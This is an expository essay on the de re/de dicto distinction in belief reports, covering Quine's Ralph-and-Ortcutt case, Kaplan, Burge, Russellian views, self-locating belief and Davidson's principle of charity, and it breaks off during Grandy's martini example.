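# Attributing beliefs to other minds: the observer's own picture of the world and the de re/de dicto distinction

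## What is the difference between de re and de dicto belief?

Philosophers and linguists distinguish two readings of a belief report such as "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition". On the de dicto ("about what is said") reading, the report describes the poem as Julie herself would, so she thinks of it as Elizabeth's and expects it to win. On the de re ("about the thing") reading, the speaker picks out the poem in whatever words suit the speaker and reports what Julie believes about it. Julie may have read the poem with no name attached and have no view about who wrote it, while the speaker knows that Elizabeth did. The example comes from Zhang and Davidson's *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, which says that on the de re reading the words "Elizabeth's poem" fit the speaker's perspective and may correspond to nothing in Julie's mind.

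People make such reports all the time, often silently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this will conclude that Jay believes she will be there and predict that he will stay away. The person who draws the conclusion is the attributor, or observer, and Jay is the believer. Beliefs, hopes, fears and suspicions are propositional attitudes, mental states that people report with a that-clause.

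A belief is different from a report of it. Galileo's belief that the earth moves was a state of Galileo, but whoever says "Galileo believes that the earth moves" chooses the English words. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove". On a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, Galileo and a modern English speaker believe the same proposition, which is true or false whatever language it is expressed in. This accounts for differences of language, but not yet for cases where the attributor and the believer share a language and have different information about the same thing. Most of the difficulty over de re and de dicto belief arises in these cases.

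Strictly, the terms "de re" and "de dicto" apply to belief reports. Philosophers also speak of de re beliefs, but they disagree about whether de re reports describe a distinct kind of mental state.

### Ralph and the spies

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the distinction its modern form in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), which begins with wants. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may want a particular boat, or she may want only "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Spanish marks the difference by the mood of the verb. Someone looking for a particular talking dog uses the indicative (*un perro que habla*), while someone who would be glad of any talking dog uses the subjunctive (*un perro que hable*).

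English has no such marking for belief, so "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of these:

(a) ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

(b) Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The symbol ∃x is the existential quantifier, read as "there is some x such that". In (a) it stands outside "believes", so (a) means that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. In (b) it stands inside, so (b) means that Ralph believes there are spies. Quine remarks that if Ralph is like most people, (b) is true and (a) is false. Michael Nelson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* that only (a) would give the FBI a reason to take an interest in Ralph.

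Quine called (a) the relational sense and (b) the notional sense; (a) is the standard example of de re belief and (b) of de dicto belief. Logicians describe the contrast as one of scope, since the quantifier has wide scope in (a) and narrow scope in (b). Scope also determines which claims the speaker endorses. According to Recanati (2000), in *Relational Belief Reports*, the speaker in (a) endorses the claim that there is such a person, while the speaker in (b) only ascribes a claim of that kind to the believer. Someone who reports (b) may therefore think that there are no spies.

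### Opacity

In most sentences, replacing one name for a thing with another name for it doesn't make a true sentence false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Istanbul, which is also Constantinople. Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The entry also gives an example where the replacement seems to fail. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but she doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" gives the sentence "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly", which sounds false.

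The standard example comes from Quine. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances, and suspects that the man is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a gray-haired man, a fairly respected member of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph does not know that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. He would sincerely say that Bernard J. Ortcutt is not a spy.

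With Quine's notation turned into plainer English, his verdicts come out like this:

| Report | In the story |
|---|---|
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. | True |
| Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy. | False |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy. | False |
| Ralph believes of the man in the brown hat that he is a spy. | True |
| Ralph believes of the man seen at the beach that he is a spy. | True |
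| Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. | True |

All six reports are about the same man. When the phrase for him is inside the that-clause, replacing it with another phrase for him can make a true report false. This is called opacity. The phrase inside the clause indicates how Ralph is thinking of Ortcutt, and Ralph thinks of him in two ways that Ralph has never connected. Philosophers call a way of thinking of something a mode of presentation. When the phrase comes after "of", it only picks out the man, so replacing it with another phrase for him can't make a true report false.

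Swapping one expression for another inside the that-clause of a de dicto report may change whether the report is true, even if the two expressions mean the same. "Lawyer" and "attorney" are dictionary synonyms, yet someone might suspect that many people doubt that everyone believes all lawyers are attorneys, without suspecting that many people doubt that everyone believes all lawyers are lawyers. Examples of this pattern, which go back to a 1952 paper by Benson Mates, suggest that no general rule determines which words can be exchanged in a de dicto report.

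Ralph believes of the man in the hat that he is a spy, and of the man at the beach that he is not. They are the same man, Ortcutt, so Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Quine accepted both de re reports as true but denied that Ralph therefore contradicts himself. Ralph would contradict himself if he believed of Ortcutt that he is both a spy and not a spy, and Quine saw no need to infer that from the two separate reports. But someone who heard only the de re reports could easily take Ralph for a fool, and could not predict that he would greet Ortcutt warmly on the beach and call the police about the man in the hat. Predicting this requires knowing the descriptions under which Ralph thinks of Ortcutt.

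Quine distrusted formula (a) because its quantifier stands outside an opaque clause but binds a variable inside it, and he recast de re belief as a relation among a believer, a thing and an attribute. The step from "believes that Ortcutt is a spy" to "believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" is called exportation, and philosophers still argue over when it is legitimate.

### Three senses of the distinction

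The position of a phrase in the sentence does not always determine whether it is open to substitution, although it has so far. Writers also use "de re" and "de dicto" for different contrasts. Nelson's supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a syntactic, a semantic and a metaphysical sense.

The syntactic sense depends only on the form of the sentence. A report is de re if a name or quantifier outside the scope of "believes" governs a pronoun or variable within that scope, as in "Bill is such that Sally believes that he is happy". Any other report is de dicto.

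In the semantic sense, a report is de re if one can swap terms for the same thing without changing its truth value, and de dicto otherwise. Suppose Sally sees a man laughing across the room and thinks "He is happy", without recognising him as her brother Bill. "Sally's brother is such that Sally believes that he is happy" is true, because "Sally's brother" and "Bill" are interchangeable there. "Sally believes that her brother is happy" does not seem to follow.

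In the metaphysical sense, a report is de re with respect to Bill if it directly attributes a property to Bill, such as being someone whom Sally believes to be happy. By contrast, "'Henry' has 5 letters" attributes a property to a name, not to Henry.

An ordinary sentence such as "Sally believes that Bill is happy" can be de dicto in one of these senses and de re in another. It is syntactically de dicto, because nothing outside the scope of "believes" governs anything inside it. Whether it is semantically de dicto depends on one's theory of names. For a follower of Frege, a name inside a that-clause brings in a mode of presentation, so replacing "Bill" with another name for him may change whether the sentence is true, and the sentence is de dicto. For what Nelson calls a naive Russellian, a name contributes only the person it stands for, so Sally's belief is a relation to a proposition that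 has Bill himself as a part. Any other proper name for Bill could then replace "Bill" without affecting the sentence's truth, and the sentence is de re. The two also disagree about the metaphysical sense. The Russellian holds that Bill really has the property of being believed by Sally to be happy, while the Fregean holds that her belief involves a mode of presentation of Bill and is only indirectly about him.

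The Russellian view implies that Lois Lane believes Clark Kent can fly, even though she would laugh at anyone who told her so. Russellians defend this by distinguishing what a person believes from the wording she would accept. Few people find this natural at first, but it is a serious position, and the definition of "de re" should not rule it in or out.

From here on, "de re" and "de dicto" are used in the semantic sense, applied to a report as its speaker means it. The syntactic sense is too narrow, since someone can say "Lois believes that Clark can fly" and mean it de re ("she does, she just wouldn't put it like that") without rearranging the sentence. The metaphysical sense requires a decision about what beliefs are made of. The substitution test can also be understood in terms of who chose the description. In a de re attribution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,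 the attributor can describe the thing however he or she likes, and the believer's protest at the wording is no reason to think the attribution false. If the believer protests at a de dicto attribution, it is false on the face of it.

"Lois believes the extraterrestrial who works at The Daily Planet likes her" is false as a de dicto report, because Lois thinks that no extraterrestrial works at her newspaper and would reject the sentence. It is true as a de re report, because the extraterrestrial is Clark and she believes that Clark likes her. A report can also be true de dicto and false de re, such as "Lois thinks that no extraterrestrial is in this conference room", said while Clark sits across the table from her.

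### Beliefs about oneself

Beliefs about oneself need a third label. The philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe that he himself was making a mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains why neither de dicto nor de re belief captures this change. No description is enough, because Perry could have believed that the only bearded man in a blue shirt was making a mess and still gone on looking for that man. A de re belief about Perry is not enough either, because every other customer could have had one without stopping to rearrange a sack. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes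 De Dicto and De Se*, gives a simpler example. A man who does not know that he is looking in a mirror sees an inkspot on a collar and thinks "His collar is stained". His belief is about himself, but it does not yet give him a reason to change his shirt. David Lewis called theKind of belief he lacks de se, "about the self", and argued that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. Critics have asked whether that makes every belief a belief about the believer. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Understanding self-ascription*, reply that the objection applies to Lewis's account of de re belief and does not affect his central proposal about de se belief.

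### Two contributors to one report

Many reports combine de re attribution, where the attributor is responsible for the words, with de dicto attribution, where the believer is. Recanati thinks that the distinction combines two separate questions: whether the belief concerns a particular individual, and whether the words for that individual reflect the believer's way of thinking. Suppose someone says "Ralph believes that Cicero denounced Catiline", choosing "Cicero" over "Tully" because Ralph knows the man only by that name. Recanati calls this reading cumulative because the speaker uses the name both to refer to the man and to show how Ralph thinks of him.

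Recanati admits that this picture is controversial. It assumes that names inside a that-clause refer just as they do elsewhere, but a parent who says "My son believes that Santa Claus will come tonight" does not seem to be referring to anyone. Recanati answers that the parent is pretending to refer, to convey something true about the child. A reader who finds the pretence strained can still accept the more modest point about Cicero, since he was a real man whom both parties can have in mind.

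Mixing also occurs in the opposite direction. Suppose James believes, on general grounds, that the shortest eye-doctor is shorter than the shortest spy. He has nobody in particular in mind and has never heard the word "oculist". If an attributor reports that James believes the shortest oculist to be shorter than the shortest spy, she is using her own word to describe his general belief, and most listeners would accept the report.

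Attributors also avoid some words that the believer would use. Suppose Jones sees Smith's mangled body and declares that Smith's murderer must be insane. Black, who knows that an escaped tiger killed Smith, will hesitate to report that "Jones thinks Smith's murderer is insane", although those are almost exactly Jones's words. Kenneth Taylor has used such reluctance to cast doubt on the idea of a purely de dicto report. A milder explanation is that Black's sentence would be true but misleading, because listeners would take her to agree that there was a murderer. This explanation has some support, since Jones can say "I believe Smith's murderer is insane" without sounding odd. On either explanation, what Black believes affects how she reports Jones's belief.

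Some believers have no words of their own. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence. He thought this was unnatural but not wrong, and compared it to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. The current did turn that way, though the comparison to a clock comes entirely from the person describing it. The English sentence about the mouse clearly comes from the observer, but it is much harder to say what the mouse contributes. It is also hard, though less obviously so, to tell which parts of a report about Ralph's, Lois's or Jones's beliefs come from the believer and which come from the person reporting them.

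## When is a belief about a particular thing?

Ralph has glimpsed Ortcutt in a brown hat, and so he believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Most people believe that there are spies without believing of anyone in particular that he is one. Many cases lie in between. A detective with a body and no suspect already has beliefs about the murderer, but if the butler did it, it is unclear whether those beliefs are about the butler. An account of when a de re report is true has to specify what relation the believer must have to the thing. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1956, when Quine argued that the most obvious way to write down a de re report makes no sense.

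### Quine's argument against quantifying in

The obvious way is the formula ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy). Logicians call this "quantifying in" because the quantifier binds a variable inside the belief clause. The formula is true if at least one thing satisfies the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy". Replacing x with "the man in the brown hat" gives a true sentence, and replacing it with "the man seen at the beach" gives a false one, although both phrases stand for Ortcutt. But whether a thing satisfies a condition can't depend on how it is described, and the letter x carries no description. Quine concluded that the question of whether Ortcutt satisfies the condition has no answer and that the formula is nonsense.

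Salmon, in *Three Perspectives on Quantifying In*, reconstructs the argument from three premises, which in plainer words are:

1. If "Ralph believes of the man seen at the beach that he is a spy" makes sense, then so does "Ralph believes that x is a spy".
2. If a sentence with an x in it makes sense, it expresses a property, and putting a phrase for x gives a truth exactly when the thing that the phrase stands for has that property.
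3. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true and "Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy" is false, although both phrases stand for Ortcutt.

The argument is valid, but Salmon rejects its second premise. In *Relational Belief* (1995) he points to the sentence "In 1978, x was a Republican". It is true with "George Bush" for x and false with "the United States President" for x, although both stood for the same man in 1990, when Salmon was writing. Nobody infers that it is meaningless to ask whether Bush himself was a Republican in 1978, and in fact he was. The second premise therefore fails for "in 1978", and Quine would need a further reason to think it holds for "believes".

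Quine called de re reports such as "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" indispensable. *Quantifying In* (Kaplan, 1968) adds Russell's example of a guest who tells a yacht owner, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is". Taken de dicto, the remark means that the guest thought the yacht was longer than itself. To make sense of it, the listener has to treat the yacht's actual length as something the guest knows now, not as part of what the guest thought earlier.

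Quine's remedy was to let "believes" relate different numbers of things. In its two-place form it relates Ralph to a proposition. In its three-place form it relates Ralph, an attribute and a man:

Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of Ortcutt.

Here "z(z is a spy)" names the attribute of being a spy. The name "Ortcutt" now stands outside the opaque part, so any other name for him can replace it, and a quantifier can safely bind that position: ∃x (Ralph believes z(z is a spy) of x). Quine held that the three-place relation is not definable in terms of the two-place one.

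If everything Ralph believes is true, and Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, then it plainly follows that Ortcutt is a spy. But Salmon points out that on Quine's account, which keeps the two relations apart, the first premise concerns propositions that Ralph believes and the second concerns the three-place relation, so the inference needs some rule that connects the two relations.

### Exportation and the shortest spy

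Quine's rule of exportation turns "believes that" into "believes of", but not the reverse. In 1956 he thought the rule was valid in general.

The first difficulty arises because Ralph also believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy. That man is Ortcutt, so by exportation Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine could accept this because he didn't combine the two de re reports into one absurd belief. But it is also true that Ralph does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy. Exporting from this sentence would give "Ralph does not believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy", which contradicts the report already exported from Ralph's belief about the man in the brown hat. An attributor may therefore export from a report of what Ralph believes, but not from a report of what he fails to believe.

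Kaplan made the difficulty worse by continuing the story. Ralph now suspends judgement about whether the man at the beach is a spy, but remains as sure as ever that the man in the hat is one. An observer would like to report that Ralph has no opinion about Ortcutt as seen at the beach. The natural way to put this in Quine's notation is that Ralph neither believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy nor believes of him that he is not. The first half is false, because Ralph believes the man in the hat is a spy, and that man is Ortcutt. The three-place relation has places for Ralph, the man and the attribute, but none for the way Ralph is thinking of the man.

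Comparisons raise a similar problem. If Ralph thinks that the man in the brown hat is taller than the man at the beach, and both are Ortcutt, then he believes of Ortcutt and Ortcutt that the first is taller than the second. The three-place form has room for only one object, so it turns this into the belief that Ortcutt is taller than himself. Kaplan later fixed this by relating Ralph to Ortcutt twice. Quine's own paper already allowed for this, since Quine let Tom believe something of Cicero and Catiline together.

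The second difficulty did more damage. Robert Sleigh and Kaplan both published it in 1968, and lecture notes from the University of Washington lay out the steps roughly like this:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies.
2. Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he or she is a spy.
4. There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Ralph can get from the first step to the second by assuming that there are finitely many spies and that no two are exactly the same height. If there really is a shortest spy, exportation leads from the second to the third, and ordinary logic leads from the third to the fourth. But Quine introduced the distinction by observing that the first is true of nearly everyone and the fourth is not. If exportation is unrestricted and there is a shortest spy, the fourth is true of nearly anyone who makes Ralph's assumptions.

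### Kaplan's vivid names

Kaplan set out to define the three-place relation that Quine had taken as basic. His first proposal was that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if there is a name α that denotes Ortcutt and Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝. (The corner marks indicate a sentence with the name α in its subject place, and "name" covers descriptions and mental images as well as proper names.) This makes exportation valid, so it also lets in the shortest spy. Kaplan therefore asked for more than denotation:

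∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝]

R(α, x, Ralph) means that α represents x to Ralph, which requires three things:

- α denotes x, so that x is the thing the name picks out.
- α is a name *of* x for Ralph, which means that it came to Ralph from x by the right sort of causal route.
- α is sufficiently vivid. A vivid name, in the words that the University of Washington notes quote from Kaplan, is a "conglomeration of images, names, and partial descriptions" with which Ralph brings x before his mind.

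Kaplan explained the causal condition by comparison with photographs. A photograph is a picture of whoever stood in front of the camera, even if it looks more like somebody else.

"The shortest spy" denotes someone, but Ralph did not get the phrase from that person, directly or indirectly. He could have come up with it no matter who the shortest spy was. The phrase also isn't vivid, so it fails two of the three conditions, and the argument stops at its second step.

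The analysis also deals with suspended judgement. "Ralph does not believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy" now has two readings:

(i) ¬∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝]

(ii) ∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ ¬(Ralph believes ⌜α is a spy⌝)]

(i) means that there is no representing name under which Ralph takes Ortcutt for a spy. This is false, because Ralph thinks the man in the brown hat is a spy. (ii) means that there is at least one representing name under which he doesn't take Ortcutt for a spy, which is true because he doesn't think the man he saw at the beach is one.

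The weak point of Kaplan's account is the vividness requirement, which he included to handle a case involving Sherlock Holmes. When Holmes first examines the victim, "the murderer" denotes the murderer and is also causally connected to him, through the wounds. If that were enough, there would already be someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer. Kaplan thought that such a report should lead one to expect an arrest, and that it would become true of Holmes only as the evidence built up.

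Salmon replies that Kaplan has confused believing something of a person with having an opinion about who the person is. A witness to a theft can pick the thief out of a police line-up without realising that he is the senior member of the House of Representatives. She believes of that man that he stole, though in another sense she has no idea who the thief is. Salmon adds that "the man in the brown hat" is hardly vivid, so by Kaplan's own test Ralph should not count as believing of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Salmon would drop the vividness condition and keep the causal one. Robin Jeshion has proposed the reverse, requiring vividness but not contact. Salmon objects that a description of the shortest spy would then produce a de re belief as soon as it was rich enough. I think Salmon's examples are convincing against both Kaplan and Jeshion, though he leaves "the right sort of causal route" about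 as vague as Kaplan did.

### Letting any description count

Roderick Chisholm, Ernest Sosa and Lynne Rudder Baker accept the step that Kaplan blocks. On their view, any description that denotes something supports a de re report about it. Chisholm called the position latitudinarianism.

The best argument that a description can be enough to make a belief about a particular thing starts from what makes the belief true. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, Crawford (2008) imagines that Ralph overhears part of a conversation and comes to believe that the man described in T. S. Eliot's poem "Mr. Apollinax" propounded logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. If the man was Bertrand Russell, whether Ralph's belief is true depends on what Russell thought. It seems natural to report that Ralph believes of Russell that he propounded logicism, even if Ralph couldn't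 recognise Russell or say anything else about him.

This example doesn't fully establish latitudinarianism, because the poem and the conversation connect Ralph to Russell causally, and Salmon could accept the report too. A clearer case needs a believer with no connection to the person the belief is about. Suppose that a sports statistician believes that the tallest entrant in tomorrow's race will win, without having met the entrants or seen their names. Ana has measured the entrants and knows that Ben is the tallest, so she tells him, "The statistician thinks you'll win." Ben would understand this, and it doesn't sound false. Latitudinarians can say that the case of the shortest spy is no different. On their view, there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and saying so sounds wrong only because listeners expect the sentence to help them find the person.

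The hardest case for latitudinarians is in Nelson's supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sally has seen nobody at Disneyland, but she has reasoned that it has exactly one visitor and that any visitor there must be happy. Brenda has been watching that visitor, Bill, from her hotel room and can see that he is having a wonderful time. A latitudinarian gives the same de re report of both women, that each believes of Bill that he is happy. But if Bill burst into tears, Brenda would change her mind and Sally would not. A latitudinarian can consistently reply that the women differ in their evidence, which doesn't affect whether the report is true. Even so, an observer who hears only the de re report can't tell whether the believer would react as Brenda would or as Sally would.

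### Burge and contact without description

In *Belief De Re* (1977), Tyler Burge holds that a de re belief puts the believer in a contextual relation to the thing, one that the believer's concepts do not fully capture. In his example, an observer sees a man approaching through fog. The observer can believe of the man that he is wearing a red cap, while seeing him too poorly to give a description that fits only him. The observer could complete the description with "the man over there", but "there" picks out a place only because of where the observer is standing.

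If that is right, Kaplan was mistaken to try to define de re belief through complete names in the believer's head. Burge agrees with Quine that no such reduction is possible, and he also worked out a reply to Kaplan on Quine's behalf. In this reply, Ralph believes Ortcutt to be *this* man (the one in the hat) and a spy. Ralph believes Ortcutt neither to be *that* man (the one at the beach) and a spy nor to be that man and not a spy. The demonstratives take the place of Kaplan's names, so suspended judgement no longer supports the reduction.

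Burge and Salmon would reject the same de re reports about the shortest spy and about Sally's belief. The hard cases for both are those where the believer has only a faint connection to the thing. Seeing a man in fog is clearly enough to have a belief about him, and remembering him or hearing about him probably is too. It is less clear whether finding his footprint is enough.

### The Russellian view

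For a Russellian, Ralph believes a singular proposition, which has Ortcutt himself as a part. This removes Quine's problem. With Ortcutt as the value of x, "Ralph believes that x is a spy" is true if Ralph believes the singular proposition about Ortcutt, whether or not he also believes the propositions about the man in the hat and the man at the beach. One two-place relation is enough, and the inference from "everything Ralph believes is true" is valid.

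The Russellian view doesn't settle how a person comes to believe a singular proposition. Salmon, a Russellian, denies that anyone believes a singular proposition about the shortest spy merely by working out that the shortest spy is a spy. He says the same about the first child to be born in the twenty-second century, even if someone names that child "Newman 1" today. Kaplan, who later became a Russellian as well, thinks that giving the name is enough. So Russellians also disagree about whether a belief about a particular thing requires contact with it.

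Singular propositions also raise a problem about consistency. In September 2006 Mary Beth Harshbarger shot her husband, and she maintained at her trial that she had thought he was a black bear. The blog post *Epistemic counterpart semantics* uses the case to illustrate the problem. She did not think that she was married to a bear, so the report "Mary thought her husband was a bear" has to be de re. But she also knew that her husband was human, so on the Russellian view she believed a singular proposition and its negation at once. Yet her state of mind seems to have been coherent as a dark shape came towards her through the woods. A commenter on the post gives the standard Russellian reply, that coherence depends on how she represented him and not on which propositions she believed. That may well be right, but it brings back modes of presentation to explain what she did.

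The post adds a puzzle about the person reporting a belief. Someone listing the Harshbargers' everyday misunderstandings could truly add that at least she never took him for a beetle or a bear. This denies the sentence she offered in court, though nobody has learned anything new in between. The usual explanation is that what "believes" conveys varies with the conversation.

Salmon, who accepts the Russellian view, imagines an observer, Kevin, who knows that the man in the hat is Ortcutt. Kevin says that Ralph does not believe that Ortcutt is a spy but does believe of Ortcutt that he is one. Most people would think Kevin is exactly right. On Salmon's view he has contradicted himself, because both halves of his report concern the same singular proposition. Kevin doesn't recognize that it is the same proposition, much as Ralph doesn't recognize that Ortcutt is the man in the hat. This theory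 of belief reports needs very strong support from elsewhere, because it implies that the best-informed attributor is confused.

### Why Quine gave the distinction up

By the time of *Intensions Revisited* (1977), Quine had concluded from the shortest spy example that exportation is not valid in general. There he considered a restricted rule that allows exporting "Ortcutt" only if there is someone whom Ralph believes to be Ortcutt, that is, only if Ralph has a view about who Ortcutt is. According to *A notorious affair called exportation* (Burdick, 1991), Jaakko Hintikka had proposed the same kind of restriction.

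Quine then decided that this condition, knowing who someone is, was worthless outside a particular conversation. A person who asks who someone is may see the face and want the name, know the name and want the face, or want to know the man's role in the community. Quine wrote that "of itself the notion is empty." If de re belief depends on knowing who someone is, and there is no general fact about when someone knows this, then there is no general fact about de re belief either.

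Recanati thinks Quine gave up too early. He argues that exportation is valid as long as the exported phrase is a genuine singular term, such as a proper name, which "the shortest spy" is not. Suppose Helen is the shortest spy. Ralph's belief that the shortest spy is left-handed would be true if anybody were both the shortest spy and left-handed, so it is not a belief about Helen. To have a belief about her, he would need to have perceived her, to remember her or to have heard of her.

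Crawford's defence instead separates being related to a particular thing from knowing which thing it is. He thinks Quine's original examples concerned only the first. If a circus hires a bounty hunter to catch its escaped lions, he is hunting particular lions even if he has never been within a hundred miles of them, because no others will earn him his fee. Crawford also adopts Brian Loar's suggestion for recording how the believer thinks of the thing. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is *both the man in the brown hat and a spy*, but has never believed of him that he is *both the man at the beach and a spy*. When Ralph begins to have doubts, he stops believing of Ortcutt that he is *both the man at the beach and not a spy*. An observer can report all of this without contradiction and without using Kaplan's names.

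The two defences give different results for the shortest spy. Crawford holds that a description can relate the believer to whatever it denotes, so on his account Ralph does have a belief about Helen, though of a weak kind that wouldn't interest the FBI. This keeps the distinction but loses most of the "vast" difference Quine saw in it, since a little reasoning about heights is enough to get from a de dicto belief to a de re one. Recanati keeps the difference large, but he then has to say which connections count as hearing about someone.

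### What the observer may be adding

The choice between these views affects what an observer can responsibly write down. Suppose a security officer knows from personnel files that the shortest spy is Helen. Ralph has told the officer that he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. She writes in her report, "Ralph believes of Helen that she is a spy." A latitudinarian will accept this as true. But a colleague who reads it will expect Ralph to distrust Helen and perhaps avoid her, although Ralph has never heard of Helen and only the officer's files connect his belief to her.

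Suppose Helen retires and a man called Ivan becomes the shortest spy. The officer will have to change her report to say that Ralph believes this of Ivan, although nothing about Ralph has changed. But she won't have to change her report about Ortcutt if he throws away the hat. Ralph will still believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy, because Ortcutt is the man he saw. To know this, the officer needs to find out what Ralph has seen, remembered or heard, which she can't learn from the files on Ortcutt.

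## Why does interpretation start from the interpreter's own beliefs?

Suppose the security officer does find out what Ralph has seen, remembered and heard. She still has to work out what he concluded from it, which she can't observe. She will probably ask herself what she would think if she kept glimpsing a man in a brown hat in suspicious places. Projection is using one's own beliefs or concepts as the starting point for describing someone else's, and several philosophers have argued that no interpreter can avoid it. They disagree about whether she should project her opinions, her standards of good reasoning, or her actual reasoning, including its mistakes.

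### Quine's dramatic act

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) distinguishes two ways of reporting speech. Someone who quotes a man's exact words reports them almost as she might report a bird call, and leaves her listeners to work out what they imply. Reporting that he said *that* the bridge was unsafe is what Quine calls an "essentially dramatic act". The reporter uses the man's remarks and other evidence to imagine the state of mind he was in, then pretends to be in that state herself and says, in her own language, what would be natural for her to say in it.

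A belief report involves the same kind of act as a report of speech, but there is less to check it against because the believer may have said nothing. Quine therefore treats a belief report as something like a quotation of what the observer imagines she would say in the believer's situation. This explains how he could express a mouse's fear of a cat in an English sentence. The observer imagines the mouse's state of mind from its behaviour, then uses the words that seem natural to her when she pretends to be in that state.

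An observer who imagines being a mouse doesn't know how much of her real self to keep. Quine finds the same difficulty in statements about what would have happened, and illustrates it with an example taken more or less from Nelson Goodman. One person may say that Caesar, put in charge of an army today, would use the atom bomb, and another that he would use catapults. Either can be sensible, because the first speaker gives Caesar modern weapons and the second leaves him with his own, depending on the point each wants to make. Similarly, if the mouse's cheese is in a trap, the observer has to set aside her knowledge of what traps are for. She presumably keeps the idea that cheese is good to eat. It is much less clear whether she should keep the idea of a cat as a kind of animal, with kittens and owners.

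Quine concluded that such reports are only better or worse for a given purpose, and that sometimes nobody could say whether one is true, even knowing all the circumstances. He still used them in daily life but excluded them from the language in which science should describe the ultimate structure of reality. One can reject that exclusion and still accept his account of how people make these reports. But the passage mostly describes what interpreters do, and doesn't show that one who tried to leave herself out of the report would fail.

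### Davidson's argument for charity

Donald Davidson, who had read drafts of Quine's book, offered an argument that she would. It concerns "radical interpretation", in which the interpreter knows neither the speaker's language nor his beliefs. The version that Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter can't understand what a speaker says without knowing a good deal about what he believes, and can't distinguish his beliefs finely without understanding what he says.
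2. She therefore needs evidence that presupposes neither. Davidson, following Quine, suggests that she use the sentences the speaker holds true. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.
3. Whether he holds a sentence true depends on what he means by it and on what he believes. She observes only the combined result.
4. To separate the two, she has to assume something about one of them. She can't start with the meanings, because she has no access to them yet, so she assumes that he and she agree about most things.
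5. She then interprets each sentence, as far as possible, so that it is true by her own lights in just the circumstances in which he accepts it.

Suppose a stranger accepts the sentence "Blen tor" whenever it rains and rejects it whenever the sky is clear. The interpreter may conclude that the sentence means "It is raining" and that the stranger can tell when it is. But she could also conclude that it means "The sky is clear" and that he is wrong about the weather every time. Both hypotheses fit everything he has accepted and rejected. She prefers the first because she can see the rain herself and assumes that he can too.

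The interpreter follows the principle of charity, which requires her to interpret others so that most of their beliefs are true and coherent by her own standards. The principle predates Davidson's argument, and Siantonas (2023) traces its development from N. L. Wilson through Quine to Davidson.

Davidson's best-known example involves two people who share a language. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with a tall mast and a smaller one behind it, but the smaller mast stands further back on a yawl. You see a ketch sailing by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may mean the same thing by "yawl" as you do and falsely believe that the boat is one. Or he may have seen correctly where the small mast is, but use "yawl" for the boats that you call ketches. Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible if your companion has good eyesight and a clear view.

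The remark fits both explanations, so you choose between them by considering what someone standing there could see, which you know because you are standing there too. In fog you might choose the other explanation. You could also test your choice by handing him binoculars, since he would correct himself if he had misjudged the mast but not if he uses the word "yawl" differently. Either way, you can safely report that he believes *of* the boat that it is handsome. The choice matters only when you report that he believes it is a yawl, using the word in your own sense.

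Davidson holds that the same principles apply when the interpreter and the speaker share no language. In that case, he says, "charity is forced on us", because nothing could count as a mistake until the interpreter has some systematic way of matching the speaker's sentences with her own. This is a stronger conclusion than Quine's. It means that an interpreter who refused to project would have no description of the speaker's beliefs, not even a neutral one.

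### The guest and the man with the martini

The argument doesn't determine which beliefs the interpreter should project from her own. If she chose the interpretation that made as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible, she would sometimes attribute the wrong ones. Richard Grandy showed this with a case in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973).

A guest has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is out of the guest's sight, and he happens to be a philosopher. The guest doesn't know that this second man is there. He has seen the glass, assumed that it contains a martini, and formed a false belief about the man holding it. An interpreter who wants to maximise truth will wrongly take the guest to have a true belief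 about the man he can't see.

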